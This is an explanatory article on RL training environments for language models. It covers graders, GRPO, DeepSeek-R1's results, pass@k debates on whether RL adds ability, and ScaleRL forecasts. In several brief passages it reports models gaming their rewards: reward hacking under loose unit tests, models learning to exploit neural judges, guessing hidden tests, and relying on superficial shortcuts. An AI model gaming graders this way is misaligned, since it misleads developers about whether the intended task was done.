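# Purpose-built reinforcement learning environments and the deliberate targeting of AI capabilities

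## How a training environment works and what it means to target an ability

A reinforcement learning environment is a real or simulated setting in which a language model attempts tasks during training and receives a score for each attempt. Developers use the scores to change the model so that behaviour that scored well becomes more frequent. The setting may be a folder of program code, a working copy of a booking website or a spreadsheet application. For most mathematics problems, it is little more than the question. The present wave of training in such environments started with OpenAI's o1 model, which was released in 2024 and trained on mathematics and coding problems with checkable answers. AI companies now build or buy environments for many abilities that they want their next models to have.

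The practice bears on an older dispute about AI progress. One side expects AI abilities to improve the way engineered products do, in directions their makers choose and at a pace they can foresee. The other expects important abilities to turn up as by-products of a search that nobody fully directs.

### From predicting text to attempting tasks

A language model is a neural network whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. It takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to each possible next token. In pretraining, the first stage, developers run large amounts of text through the model and adjust the weights to raise the probability of the token that actually comes next. The result is called the base model. The AI company Reflection pretrained its Beam model on 23.8 trillion tokens, according to the *Beam Model Technical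 Report* (2026).

Base models learn some grammar, facts, arithmetic and programming because predicting all kinds of text well requires them. Nobody lists the skills a base model should learn, and the training objective doesn't score any skill separately. Developers still influence the result by choosing the mix of text. Reflection, for example, curated its web pages, code and scientific documents separately.

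In supervised fine-tuning, which usually comes next, the model imitates example solutions. In reinforcement learning (RL), the developer instead supplies a task and a way of recognising success. The model makes its own attempts, and the training algorithm changes the weights to make attempts that score well more likely.

For some years the score came mostly from human preferences. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict which answer they will prefer, and its predictions serve as the reward. In *2025 LLM Year in Review*, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy (2025) described pretraining, supervised fine-tuning and human feedback as the stable recipe at the start of that year. Laboratories then added a major new stage, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The name comes from *Tulu 3* (2024), an Allen Institute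 for AI project that kept the existing set-up but replaced the preference model with a checking function, which gave 10 points for a correct answer and none for any other. A survey, *Reinforcement Learning for Large Model* (2025), lists the usual checks, including unit tests for code and exact matching for mathematical answers.

Training on a collection of checkable tasks lets developers target a particular ability, whereas preference data push a model towards answers that people like, whatever the subject. But verifiable rewards are available only for tasks where somebody can write a test for the result.

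### One task, from the prompt to the grade

Chris Barber and Denain, writing for the research group Epoch AI, gathered the views of 18 people at AI laboratories and at startups that build environments. The industry uses its terms loosely, but in Barber and Denain's account, an environment is the set of actions the model can take, together with the files, programs or simulated application that determine what those actions do. A task is a prompt stating an objective, plus a grader that scores how far the model achieved it. One copy of a spreadsheet program may be used for hundreds of tasks, while a coding environment more often has only one.

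Suppose a code repository contains a function that returns the wrong date in leap years, and a test that fails because of it. To make this a training task, a builder saves the repository as it was before the fix and writes a prompt that describes the fault and asks for a repair. *SWE-Master* (2026), which trains software agents in this way, gives the model three tools for running commands, editing files and submitting the finished work. Each repository is stored in a Docker image, a package that holds the code and everything it needs to run, so that every attempt can start from an identical copy. The project used about 13,000 of these images, which already contained the unit tests.

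A rollout is one complete attempt at a task. The model writes a command, the environment runs it and returns the output, and the model reads that output before writing the next command. The maintainers of OpenEnv, a common interface for environments, describe this loop in the Agentic AI Foundation's *Training agents for real-world tasks with OpenEnv* (2026). The training program calls "reset" to start an episode, then calls "step" for each action and gets back an observation, a numerical reward and a flag for whether the episode is over. In the leap-year case, the model might list the files, run the failing test, open the date function, change a line, run the test again and submit.

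Then the grader runs the tests. It checks that the test that used to fail now passes, and that the tests that passed before still do, in case the repair broke something else in the library. If everything passes, the reward is 1; otherwise it is 0. The quality of the repair has no other effect on the score. One researcher told Barber and Denain that many solutions may pass the unit tests while some reflect better engineering decisions. If the tests are loose, a rollout can earn the full reward without doing what the task's author intended, which is known as reward hacking.

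### The weight update

A single score of 1 or 0 is hard to learn from, because it gives no indication of what an ordinary attempt at that task would earn. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used algorithm that DeepSeek published in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), solves this by running the same task several times and comparing the rollouts with one another. Each rollout receives an "advantage":

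advantage = (reward of the rollout − mean reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

If two of eight rollouts of the leap-year task succeed, the mean reward is 2/8 = 0.25. The variance is 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.1875, and its square root, the standard deviation, is 0.433. Each success gets an advantage of 0.75 ÷ 0.433, or about +1.73, and each failure gets −0.25 ÷ 0.433, or about −0.58. The total advantage of the two successes is equal in size to that of the six failures, with the opposite sign.

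| Successes in 8 rollouts | Mean reward | Standard deviation | Advantage of a success | Advantage of a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | 0.125 | 0.331 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.433 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | 0.875 | 0.331 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 1 | 0 | 0 | – |

The algorithm assigns the rollout's advantage to every token in it. It then adjusts the weights to make tokens from rollouts with a positive advantage more probable and tokens from rollouts with a negative advantage less probable. A limit on the size of each change and a penalty for drifting too far from a reference model keep training stable. Since every token in a rollout gets the same advantage, a pointless command in a successful attempt is reinforced as much as the line that fixed the bug. It takes many rollouts to separate the steps that contribute to success from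 those that merely accompany it.

The formula varies between papers. The figures above use the standard deviation as defined in *Klear-Reasoner* (2025). *Thompson-Sampled Curriculum for GRPO* (Koyluoglu, 2026) uses the sample standard deviation, which is slightly larger and would give +1.62 and −0.54. *Max Out GRPO Signal* (2026) omits the division because it gives rare successes very heavy weight. With the division, a lone success among 64 rollouts would have an advantage of nearly 8.

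All of these versions give the same result for the top and bottom rows of the table. When all eight rollouts fail, or all eight succeed, every reward equals the mean, every advantage is zero, and the task contributes nothing to the update, so the computer time spent on it is wasted. Koyluoglu measured how often this happens on a pool of 37,970 mathematics prompts. Qwen3-1.7B, a small model that had not yet had this training, got either none or all of its eight answers right on 51.4% of them.

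### Why a task has to be possible already

A builder who wants to train a difficult ability therefore needs tasks that the model already solves some of the time. If the model succeeds at a task with probability p, the chance that n rollouts include at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. At a pass rate of 2%, this chance is about 15% with eight rollouts, 73% with 64 and 92% with 128. At a pass rate of one in a thousand, 64 rollouts contain a success only 6% of the time, so about 94% of groups are wasted. For this reason, several people gave Barber and Denain a rule of thumb that a task should have a minimum pass rate of around 2 to 3%, or at least one success in 64 or 128 rollouts. A task that the model never solves may also be impossible because it was built incorrectly, unless a person has solved it independently. One interviewee suggested discarding a task once its pass rate reaches about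 70%.

Builders can extend training to problems that a model rarely solves. On the hard problems in *Max Out GRPO Signal*, ordinary GRPO found a correct answer within 16 attempts only about 35% of the time. *Max Out GRPO Signal* therefore gives the model the opening of a reference solution and trains it to finish. The model must still succeed sometimes, even if only with help, because this kind of RL strengthens what a model already does occasionally. Developers can therefore measure pass rates before training to get some idea of which tasks are within reach.

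The limit also moves during training. Barber and Denain heard that some tasks at 0% become learnable after a number of training steps, and Koyluoglu cites a study of search agents in which about 20% of the queries went from giving no signal to giving some. An ability might therefore stay at zero for a long time, receive no direct training, and then improve quickly once practice on easier tasks has brought it within range. Progress could thus be abrupt even in a programme where someone chose every task deliberately.

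Targeting an ability means building or buying tasks whose graders reward it, at a difficulty where the model sometimes succeeds. The tasks may exercise a narrower ability than the one they are named for. Turing, a company that sells training data, built an environment for scheduling meetings. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, agents succeeded about 90% of the time when the task gave the calendar's exact identifier and about 40% when it described the calendar in ordinary language. A developer who used only tasks with exact identifiers would be targeting a narrower ability than scheduling.

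The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel sees this piecemeal approach as a bad sign. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, he described laboratories trying to "bake in" skills such as navigating a browser or building financial models in Excel, and argued that the effort would be pointless if models were close to learning on the job as people do.

### Evolution and engineering

The dispute over whether AI progress will be smooth or abrupt began with a comparison between humans and apes. Humans split from chimpanzees only a few million years ago and then became far more capable at an unprecedented rate. Some writers, notably Eliezer Yudkowsky, have taken this as evidence that AI systems will at some point make a similar leap.

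Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, answered in his essay "Takeoff speeds" (2018) that the leap reflects what evolution was selecting for. Richard Ngo named this the changing selection pressures argument in his 2020 essay *Continuing the takeoffs debate*. Chimpanzee evolution was not primarily selecting for technology, science or the accumulation of culture, so small changes that would have made chimpanzees much better at these things could go unselected for a very long time. Selection does not favor skills because they will matter to distant descendants, and it acts on individuals, who gain little from passing on knowledge even when the group gains a lot. Once the pressures shifted, progress on the neglected skills was fast. Developers will be selecting for useful systems all along, so Christiano argues that "progress in usefulness is much more likely to be linear."

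In the discussion below Ngo's essay, the alignment researcher Rohin Shah illustrated the point with his own education. If a physics student takes up abstract algebra late and learns it quickly, a plot of algebra ability alone shows a sudden jump. The student's ability at physics, the subject the student was working on, made no such jump. Shah added that the argument only requires developers to keep judging their systems by usefulness, not to be cleverer than evolution.

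An RL environment fits Christiano's premise very closely, because someone picks a useful skill and the algorithm selects for it, rollout by rollout. But his argument for steady progress covers only the measure that developers optimise, and he wrote that features of a technology that nobody is optimising change rapidly all the time. An environment full of broken repositories therefore gives a reason to expect steady progress at repairing repositories, but not in whatever else the training alters.

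Ngo based his objection on the claim that modern machine-learning systems are mostly "designed" by their optimisers, with human insight "only contributing at a high level". Developers do not understand the details of what the optimiser builds, so they may be slow to find a simple change that would make a system much more powerful. They may also be unable to convey to the optimiser what they want. Ngo called the likely result capabilities misspecification, in which systems have abilities that are not quite the ones their developers intended. He thought it plausible that developers would train on whatever demanding tasks were easiest to measure and hope that the skills carried over.

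That was five years before RLVR became a standard training stage, and it describes RLVR rather well. The grader in the leap-year example scores the final state of the repository, not how the model got there. Over thousands of such tasks, a model might learn to read error messages closely, to guess what hidden tests contain, or to keep trying when a first repair fails, though nobody specified any of these behaviors. Karpathy, quoted by Barber and Denain, said that models trained on verifiable tasks "spontaneously develop strategies" that look to people like reasoning. Neither the prompt nor the grader determines how far such strategies generalize beyond the training tasks.

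The two sides also disagree about why chimpanzees lacked culture. If the only reason was that nothing selected for it, steady selection would have produced it gradually, and Christiano is right. But culture may be of little use until other skills pass a threshold. Ngo points to work by Lewis and Laland on how faithfully animals copy one another. If each copy of a skill succeeds 90% of the time, a chain of transmission lasts about ten steps on average, and at 95% it lasts about twenty. Where usefulness jumps at such a threshold, a developer who aims steadily at usefulness will meet the jump too. A commenter replied that some skills are easier to copy than others, so the number of skills a species can pass on need not jump even if each skill does. Similarly, a model that trains on thousands of tasks of graded difficulty could improve sharply in single abilities while its average rises smoothly.

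Ngo estimated the probabilities of different main reasons why other species lack advanced culture: 45% that they weren't selected for it, 40% that it is of little use to them, and 15% that it is too complex. He stressed that these numbers were very rough. He found Christiano's argument plausible but "far from fully convincing". Quintin Pope has since defended a position close to Christiano's in *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?*, arguing that the human leap had causes specific to evolution. In Redwood Research's *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up*, Ryan Greenblatt doubts that rapidly improving the quality of RL environments will push progress above its existing trend.

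There is not much more to get out of chimpanzees. Training runs are better evidence, provided that one asks separate questions of them.

### Three tests

Testing whether RL improved the targeted ability requires comparing the same model before and after RL, on problems that were not in the training set. *Tulu 3* is an early example, with modest gains. Its developers targeted school mathematics, competition mathematics and following precise instructions. In the version with 8 billion weights, scores on the matching benchmarks rose from 84.3 to 87.6, from 42.0 to 43.7 and from 81.1 to 82.4, respectively. In the version with 70 billion, the school mathematics score stayed at 93.5, where there was little room left to improve.

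Developers can steer capability growth only if they can raise one ability while holding back another, so an unplanned gain is as much evidence against steering as an unplanned loss. The smaller Tulu model lost half a point on a test of general knowledge and 1.7 points on safety tests. Some trial runs raised the school mathematics score as high as 89.4, but those models tended to do worse on other tasks. *DeepSeekMath* reports that RL on questions related to two English-language mathematics benchmarks also raised the score on a Chinese one from 84.6% to 88.8%. Its developers classed the Chinese test as outside the training domain, but it could as easily be called the same ability in another language. Such a result is hard to interpret without knowing how different the untargeted task is from the targeted one.

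A prediction of how much an ability will improve, and when, counts only if it was made before the training. Reflection generated more than 100 million rollouts for Beam in four weeks and found that capabilities kept improving as it used more computing power for RL, with no sign of a plateau. Such a regular trend makes forecasting look feasible, but Reflection observed it afterwards, on a suite of evaluations it had chosen.

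The answers can differ. A developer may improve exactly the ability it targeted and still be surprised by how much or how soon it improved. It may also predict a side effect accurately and have no way to prevent it.

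## DeepSeek-R1: reasoning trained on mathematics and code with checkable answers

OpenAI announced o1 on September 12, 2024. On that year's American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a hard competition for high-school students, o1 solved 74% of the problems with one attempt each, compared with 12% for OpenAI's earlier model GPT-4o. *Learning to reason with LLMs* (OpenAI, 2024) attributed the improvement to reinforcement learning on the chain of thought, the working a model writes out before its answer. Accuracy rose smoothly as OpenAI used more computing power for this training, and also when the finished model had longer to reason. OpenAI wrote that o1 had learned to correct its mistakes, break hard steps into simpler ones and change approach when stuck. OpenAI didn't disclose the tasks, the rewards or the base model in the announcement, so outsiders could not tell how much of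 this it had trained for directly.

The Chinese company DeepSeek published its own method in January 2025. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes two models built on the same base: R1-Zero and R1, a more polished model for users. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) published a revised version of the paper in *Nature* that September, as *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*. R1-Zero is more useful here because its only training after pretraining was RL.

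### Training R1-Zero

DeepSeek built R1-Zero from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a model with 671 billion weights that it had pretrained on 14.8 trillion tokens. It skipped supervised fine-tuning, so R1-Zero was not trained on example solutions after pretraining. Guo and colleagues suspected that human ways of reasoning would limit what the model explored. Written solutions also tend to leave out the moments when a person checks or reconsiders a step.

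DeepSeek's reasoning tasks included 26,000 mathematics problems, from regional contests up to international olympiads. The rest were 17,000 programming-contest questions, 8,000 bugs from real software projects, 22,000 multiple-choice science questions and 15,000 logic problems. DeepSeek left out mathematical proofs because their correctness is hard to determine.

DeepSeek used the same template for every prompt, instructing the model to reason before answering. Two fixed rules, weighted equally, determined the reward. The model earned an accuracy reward if its final answer matched the reference or its program passed the tests, and a format reward if it put its reasoning between a specified pair of markers. DeepSeek didn't use a neural network to judge answers to the reasoning tasks, because it had found that models learn to exploit such judges in long training runs.

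DeepSeek trained the model with GRPO, using 32 questions per step and 16 attempts at each, for a total of about 5.3 million attempts over 10,400 steps. The run took about 198 hours on 512 GPUs. DeepSeek put the cost at $202,000, not counting pretraining.

Accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, or 86.7% when DeepSeek took the most common of several answers. On MATH, a test with five levels of difficulty, accuracy on the easiest three levels soon reached 90–95% and stayed there, while accuracy on the hardest rose from about 55% to 90%. DeepSeek removed pretraining text that overlapped with the test questions but conceded that paraphrased versions could have remained. The finished R1 later solved 75% of AIME 2025, which was too recent to be in its training data, so leaked questions probably explain little of the gain.

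The responses also grew steadily longer. Length and accuracy both jumped at step 8,200, according to the paper because DeepSeek had just doubled the maximum response length from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens. DeepSeek therefore chose when the jump happened, although nothing in the paper suggests that it had predicted the size. Someone who saw only the graph could mistake the jump for a spontaneous breakthrough.

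### What DeepSeek rewarded and what it got

DeepSeek targeted correct answers. The template and the format reward also called for some reasoning before the answer, but didn't specify its length or whether the model should check it. DeepSeek counted how often the model used ten words that often signal second thoughts, such as "mistake", "verify" and "however". By the end of training, they were five to seven times as frequent as at the start. "Wait" was almost absent early on, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and spiked after step 8,000. In one solution from partway through training, the model stops in the middle of some algebra, writes that this is an "aha moment" and goes back over the problem step by step.

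So the model picked up habits that no reward measured, because they helped it reach right answers. But these habits already existed in base models, where earlier studies cited in *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) found backtracking and verification. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, reproduce an AIME solution by Qwen2.5-7B, a base model without RL. The task is to count the residents of a town who own four particular things. The model arrives at a negative number, writes that this is impossible, starts again twice and ends with the correct answer, 73. Yue and colleagues picked this solution out of 2,048 attempts, so it shows that the habit existed but not how common it was.

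DeepSeek's base model may have had a head start. Its pretraining text included many web pages with answers written by OpenAI's models, and DeepSeek says the model had been exposed to a significant amount of worked reasoning. To test whether this mattered, DeepSeek used RL to train Qwen2-Math-7B, which came out before o1. After about 10,000 steps, that model solved 22.3% of AIME 2024, compared with 7.9% for the version its makers had fine-tuned to follow instructions. RL can therefore improve a model that wasn't trained on o1-style reasoning, though the model may still have learned to re-check its work from human writing.

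Training also had unwelcome effects on R1-Zero, which mixed Chinese and English within a single solution and produced reasoning that was hard to read. The table gives percentage scores for the base model, R1-Zero, DeepSeek-V3 (the conventional assistant DeepSeek built on the same base) and R1.

| Test | What it measures | Base model | R1-Zero | DeepSeek-V3 | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | competition mathematics | 15.6 | 77.9 | 39.2 | 79.8 |
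| LiveCodeBench | programming-contest problems | – | 50.0 | 36.2 | 65.9 |
| SWE-bench Verified | software engineering | – | 43.2 | 42.0 | 49.2 |
| Aider-Polyglot | software engineering, with answers as code edits | – | 12.2 | 49.6 | 53.3 |
| IF-Eval | following format instructions | 58.6 | 46.6 | 86.1 | 83.3 |
| SimpleQA | recalling little-known facts | 20.1 | 30.3 | 24.9 | 30.1 |

R1-Zero became worse than its base model at following instructions and better at recalling facts, although DeepSeek gave it no training tasks for either. Its training data did include 22,000 science questions, so its score of 75.8% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, can't be assumed to be another unplanned gain. Testing whether practice in mathematics improves other subjects would require experiments that train on each subject separately.

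For R1, DeepSeek corrected the faults it had noticed. It first fine-tuned the base model on a few thousand readable solutions, which improved instruction-following, but the model scored only 59.0% on AIME. A round of RL brought the score back to 74.0%. During this round, DeepSeek added a reward for the share of words in the intended language. This stopped the model from mixing languages, though it slightly lowered coding scores in a test on a smaller model. More fine-tuning on about 800,000 examples and a second round of RL produced the final model.

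R1 remained weak in areas where it had had little practice. It beat 96.3% of human competitors at programming contests on the site Codeforces, up from 58.7% for DeepSeek-V3, but improved much less on SWE-bench Verified, from 42.0% to 49.2%. DeepSeek said it had done little RL on software-engineering tasks because attempts take a long time to evaluate. R1 also couldn't use tools such as search engines or calculators. DeepSeek said an environment for tool use would not be hard to build and expected the next version to solve the problem. The results are decent evidence for steering, since the large gains came where DeepSeek had plenty of tasks, but DeepSeek-V3 had been through different training of its own, so the comparison isn't a clean experiment.

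### Does the training create ability or bring it out?

Guo and colleagues hoped that unrestricted RL would produce new reasoning capabilities, but concluded that pretrained models already have "substantial potential for complex reasoning tasks". DeepSeek's early attempts with two smaller base models failed. As their responses grew longer, these models repeated themselves and made no meaningful progress on AIME. The same approach worked on base models with 32 billion weights or more. The result for Qwen2-Math-7B suggests that size was not the only obstacle, since that model is small but specialises in mathematics.

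Yue and colleagues tested whether RL lets a model solve problems that its base model cannot. The usual score, pass@1, is based on a single attempt, so a model that solves a problem once in a hundred attempts will nearly always appear to fail. They therefore used pass@k, which counts a problem as solved if any of k attempts succeeds, with k as high as 1,024. They compared base models with their RL-trained versions on several mathematics tests, and on programming and problems with pictures. The RL-trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models caught up and usually overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva mathematics test, a base model with 32 billion weights was about 9 percentage points ahead of its RL-trained version at 128 attempts.

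In one of their training runs, pass@1 on 821 competition problems held back from training rose from 10.2% to 28.3% over 450 steps, while pass@256 fell from 69.1% to 63.9%.

A model can become more accurate and still solve fewer problems. Suppose a test has two problems, and the base model solves problem A in 20% of attempts and problem B in 2%. After RL, it solves A in 90% of attempts and B in 0.1%.

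| | Success on A | Success on B | pass@1 | pass@10 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 20% | 2% | 11% | 54% | 99.7% |
| After RL | 90% | 0.1% | 45% | 50% | 61% |

With 256 attempts at each problem, the base model almost certainly solves both, since its chance of missing B every time is 0.98²⁵⁶, or about 0.6%. The trained model always solves A but has only a 23% chance of solving B at least once, even though its average accuracy is four times the base model's.

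GRPO can produce this pattern because most groups of attempts at B contain no success and so provide no training signal, while attempts at A provide one almost every time. If the two problems need different methods, training strengthens the method for A at the expense of the one for B. The model's answers also become less varied. Yue and colleagues tried to reverse this by raising the randomness of the trained model's output to match the base model's. That helped a little, but the base model still did better at high k.

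A model with 256 attempts has many chances to guess the right answer, so Yue and colleagues read the solutions to the hardest problems that the models had solved in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions. The base model had answered 25 of these problems correctly, and for 24 of them at least one correct answer came from valid reasoning. Guessing is much less of a concern in programming, where a solution has to pass every test.

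They then listed which problems each model could solve. On AIME 2024, the base model solved 23 of 30 problems, and the RL-trained model solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. On a sample of programming problems, the RL-trained model solved 20, and its starting model had solved all but one of those. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 school mathematics problems that a model got wrong before RL and right afterwards. The base model solved all 29 when it had 64 attempts at each.

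Pass@k can detect a real expansion of ability. Yue and colleagues also tested a model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's solutions, and it beat its base model at every k. DeepSeek found a similar gap between imitation and RL. On a base model with 32 billion parameters, RL gave a score of 47.0% on AIME 2024, and imitating R1 gave 72.6%.

### Longer training and other tests

The run that Yue and colleagues followed used about 460,000 attempts, less than a tenth as many as R1-Zero's. They left open whether a model trained with much more RL would eventually overtake the base model. According to *CoScale-RL* (2026), a project called ProRL claims that it does, and that prolonged training alone extends what a model can solve. *CoScale-RL* still considers this hard without a large set of example solutions.

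*Ring-Zero* (2026) applied R1-Zero's recipe to a trillion-parameter model. Pass@1024 rose early in training and then levelled off, while pass@1 kept climbing. RL therefore increased the range of problems the model could solve at first, then mainly made it more reliable. Even the early gains might not be new ability, since *Ring-Zero* describes them as reasoning patterns dormant since pretraining.

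The result also depends on the task and the model. In *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025), a model with 32 billion weights trained with RL outperformed its base model on AIME at every k tested. RL also extended what models could solve on zebra puzzles, in which clues determine who lives in which house. These puzzles are probably rarer than mathematics in pretraining text, so the base model may have had less ability for RL to bring out. According to the same paper, pass@k is sensitive to the settings used to generate answers.

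The claim that RL never adds anything is therefore too strong, but most of the evidence favours Yue and colleagues for ordinary mathematics and programming and for models of the size that academic groups can train.

Part of the disagreement comes from how a model's limit is defined. As Yue and colleagues acknowledge, random typing would solve any problem given an astronomical number of attempts, so whether an ability was "already there" depends on how many attempts one allows. A solution that turns up once in 10,000 attempts can be useful if a grader is available to pick it out, but is otherwise of little use. At the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, a version of o1 with extra programming training scored 213 points with 50 submissions per problem and 362, enough for a gold medal, with 10,000.

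RL may also improve scores without improving reasoning. Alam and Rastogi (2025), in *Limits of Generalization in RLVR*, trained models on two kinds of combinatorial problem with a single best solution. Scores rose, but often because the models relied more on superficial shortcuts.

### Putting known skills together

*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that making small steps more reliable can be enough to create a new ability. Suppose a problem takes 20 steps and the model gets each one right 60% of the time, independently of the others. It solves the whole problem about once in 27,000 attempts, so even pass@256 is below 1%. If training on easier problems raises the reliability of each step to 95%, the model solves the whole problem 36% of the time. The training makes the problem solvable in practice without teaching the model any new steps. Progress would also look abrupt,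 because at 80% per step the model still solves the whole problem only about 1% of the time.

Real mathematics problems are a poor test of whether RL teaches a model new skills, because nobody knows exactly what the base model has seen. In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) therefore used made-up operations on strings of letters. If g reverses a string and f moves each letter one place along the alphabet, then g turns "abc" into "cba" and f turns that into "dcb". A model that knows f and g separately may still fail when it has to apply one after the other. Yuan and colleagues report that RL taught models to do this, and they call the results "genuinely new skills".

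*RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies* supports them with experiments on a small model whose entire pretraining data the researchers knew. After RL, the model solved problems that the pretrained version rarely solved, even with far more attempts.

Other experiments found that RL could extend a model's ability to combine operations but could not create it. In *Select and Improve* (2026), RL taught a model to solve problems that chained three to five calculations together if it had first seen worked examples with two. Without those examples, RL achieved nothing, although the model could do each calculation separately. *Select and Improve* notes that this is in tension with Yuan and colleagues' result. *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) found a similar pattern with chains of four string operations. With RL alone, accuracy stayed below 3%. Training first on composed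 examples raised it to about 40%, and RL then raised it to about 50% with half as much training.

The experiments may disagree because the models differed in how often they got a combination right by luck before RL began. A few worked examples can supply the first successes. *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026), which reused the 24 string operations of Yuan and colleagues, fits this explanation. Fine-tuning first showed the model how to combine some of the operations, and RL then improved its accuracy on combinations that had appeared in neither stage.

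How far the skill extends depends on the problem. In *OMEGA* (2025), RL raised accuracy on separate mathematical skills, often to above 69%, but most models still failed when a problem needed two of them together. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) had more success with programs that simulate moving objects. After a model practised behaviours separately, such as rotating boxes and moving boxes, its accuracy on programs that combined them rose from near zero to 60–70%. *RL Grokking Recipe* suggests that joining two pieces of code is easier than inventing a new line of reasoning. In both studies, accuracy stayed near zero on most problems that needed a different kind of solution.

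### What this means for targeting

If RL mainly brings out existing ability, the base model limits what a developer can target. Developers can measure pass rates before training to see which of their own tasks the model could learn, but nobody has a list of everything a base model can do once in a thousand attempts. Pass@k covers only problems that somebody has collected and can grade. A short training run could be enough to make an untested ability reliable. Training on another task could also improve the ability if it helps with that task, as happened with re-checking in R1-Zero.

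Leaving tasks out also doesn't remove an ability the base model already has. Once the weights are public, other people can build the missing environment and run the RL themselves, at a small fraction of the cost of pretraining.

If RL can also build new skills out of old ones, a list of the old ones would not cover everything a model can do. The 24 string operations of Yuan and colleagues can form 576 chains of two and 331,776 chains of four. A developer who trains a model on short chains can reasonably expect it to improve on longer ones, but could not test them all. Nobody knows what the basic operations are for real skills.

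## ScaleRL: forecasting what a training run will reach

DeepSeek could explain afterwards why R1-Zero's accuracy jumped at step 8,200, but its paper does not forecast what accuracy the run would reach. Pretraining is easier to plan because a developer can train several small models, plot their error at predicting text against the computing power used, and extend the line to a much larger model. To bring RL closer to that predictability, *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) tests whether the earlier part of a run can predict its final performance. The experiments, done at Meta, took more than 400,000 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one chip running for an hour).

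### The curve and its four numbers

Most of the experiments used a model with 8 billion weights, which the researchers first fine-tuned on worked solutions. They then trained it with RL on Polaris-53K, a collection of about 53,000 mathematics problems with checkable answers, holding out 1,000 problems chosen at random. Every 100 training steps, the model attempted each held-out problem 16 times, and the pass rate was the share of correct attempts.

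Khatri and colleagues forecast this pass rate. The model never trained on the 1,000 test problems, but they came from the same collection as its training problems.

The researchers fitted the pass rates with an S-shaped curve:

R(C) = R0 + (A − R0) / (1 + (Cmid/C)^B)

C is the computing power used so far, in GPU-hours, and R(C) is the pass rate at that point. R0 is the pass rate where the curve starts, and A is the ceiling it approaches if training continues indefinitely. Cmid is the computing power at which the model has made half of the total gain. B controls how steep the curve is, and a larger B means that more of the gain comes close to the midpoint.

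Here is an invented example, with R0 = 0.30, A = 0.60 and Cmid = 10,000 GPU-hours. The last column changes only B.

| GPU-hours | Pass rate if B = 1 | Pass rate if B = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.327 | 0.303 |
| 10,000 | 0.450 | 0.450 |
| 50,000 | 0.550 | 0.588 |
| 100,000 | 0.573 | 0.597 |

With B = 1, the first 10,000 hours add 15 percentage points and the last 50,000 add about two.

The early part of such a curve is little help in estimating the ceiling. A second invented run has the same R0 and B, but A = 0.90 and Cmid = 20,000. At 1,000 hours its pass rate is 0.329, almost the same as the first run's 0.327, and at 2,000 hours the two are still less than half a percentage point apart. At 100,000 hours the second run reaches 0.80 and the first 0.57. Early measurements are too noisy to distinguish the two runs, so a forecaster has to wait until the curve begins to bend.

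A run's limit is therefore hard to estimate while its performance is still climbing. The middle of an S-curve looks like a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of computing power, and the steady improvement that Reflection reported for Beam could be the middle of one.

### How good was the forecast?

The largest run used 100,000 GPU-hours, about as many as DeepSeek's R1-Zero, though on newer chips and with a far smaller model. Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours, leaving out roughly the first 1,500, when the pass rate rises quickly and does not yet follow the S-shape. They then extended the curve to 100,000 GPU-hours, and the measured pass rates stayed close to it.

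The paper compares the fitted ceilings but gives no single figure for the forecast's error. A fit to the first half of the run gave A = 0.645, and a fit to the whole run gave 0.655, one percentage point higher. Three repeat runs of a smaller experiment gave ceilings that varied by at most 0.015 in either direction, so Khatri and colleagues treat 0.02 as the margin of error.

This is accurate, but the test was fairly easy. With the published values for this run (A = 0.645, B = 1.70 and Cmid = 10,909), the formula gives 93% of the model's total gain by 50,000 hours and 98% by 100,000. The second half of the run could therefore add only about three points, whatever the starting pass rate, and a prediction of no further change would also have come close.

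The same method worked on Llama 4 Scout, a larger model with 16 expert subnetworks. The researchers fitted a curve to the first 16,000 hours and extended it to 45,000, nearly three times as far. By the same calculation, Scout had already made about 90% of its gain at 16,000 hours.

Still, the forecast could have failed if training had become unstable, as it did with other methods in the study, or if the model had found a new approach and risen above the curve. The choice of curve also mattered a great deal. When Khatri and colleagues fitted a power law, the usual choice for pretraining, to the same first half of the run, it gave a ceiling of 1.0, meaning the model would eventually solve everything. Leaving out the first 5,000 hours lowered that ceiling to 0.74. The S-curve gave a ceiling of 0.645 with or without those hours.

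Waiting for the bend also takes a lot of compute, since the forecast for the largest run needed half of the run. The method is more useful for comparing training recipes in shorter runs and choosing one to scale up, which is what Khatri and colleagues mainly wanted it for.

### The ceiling depends on the recipe

ScaleRL, the recipe the researchers settled on, combines existing techniques. They compared three loss functions, the formulas that turn rewards into changes to the weights. Two newer ones, GSPO and CISPO, reached a much higher ceiling than DAPO, a popular variant of GRPO. The researchers chose CISPO because it was more stable. They also tried dividing advantages by the standard deviation of each group, by that of the whole batch, or not at all. All three gave similar results, so the division that papers on GRPO disagree about seems to matter little here.

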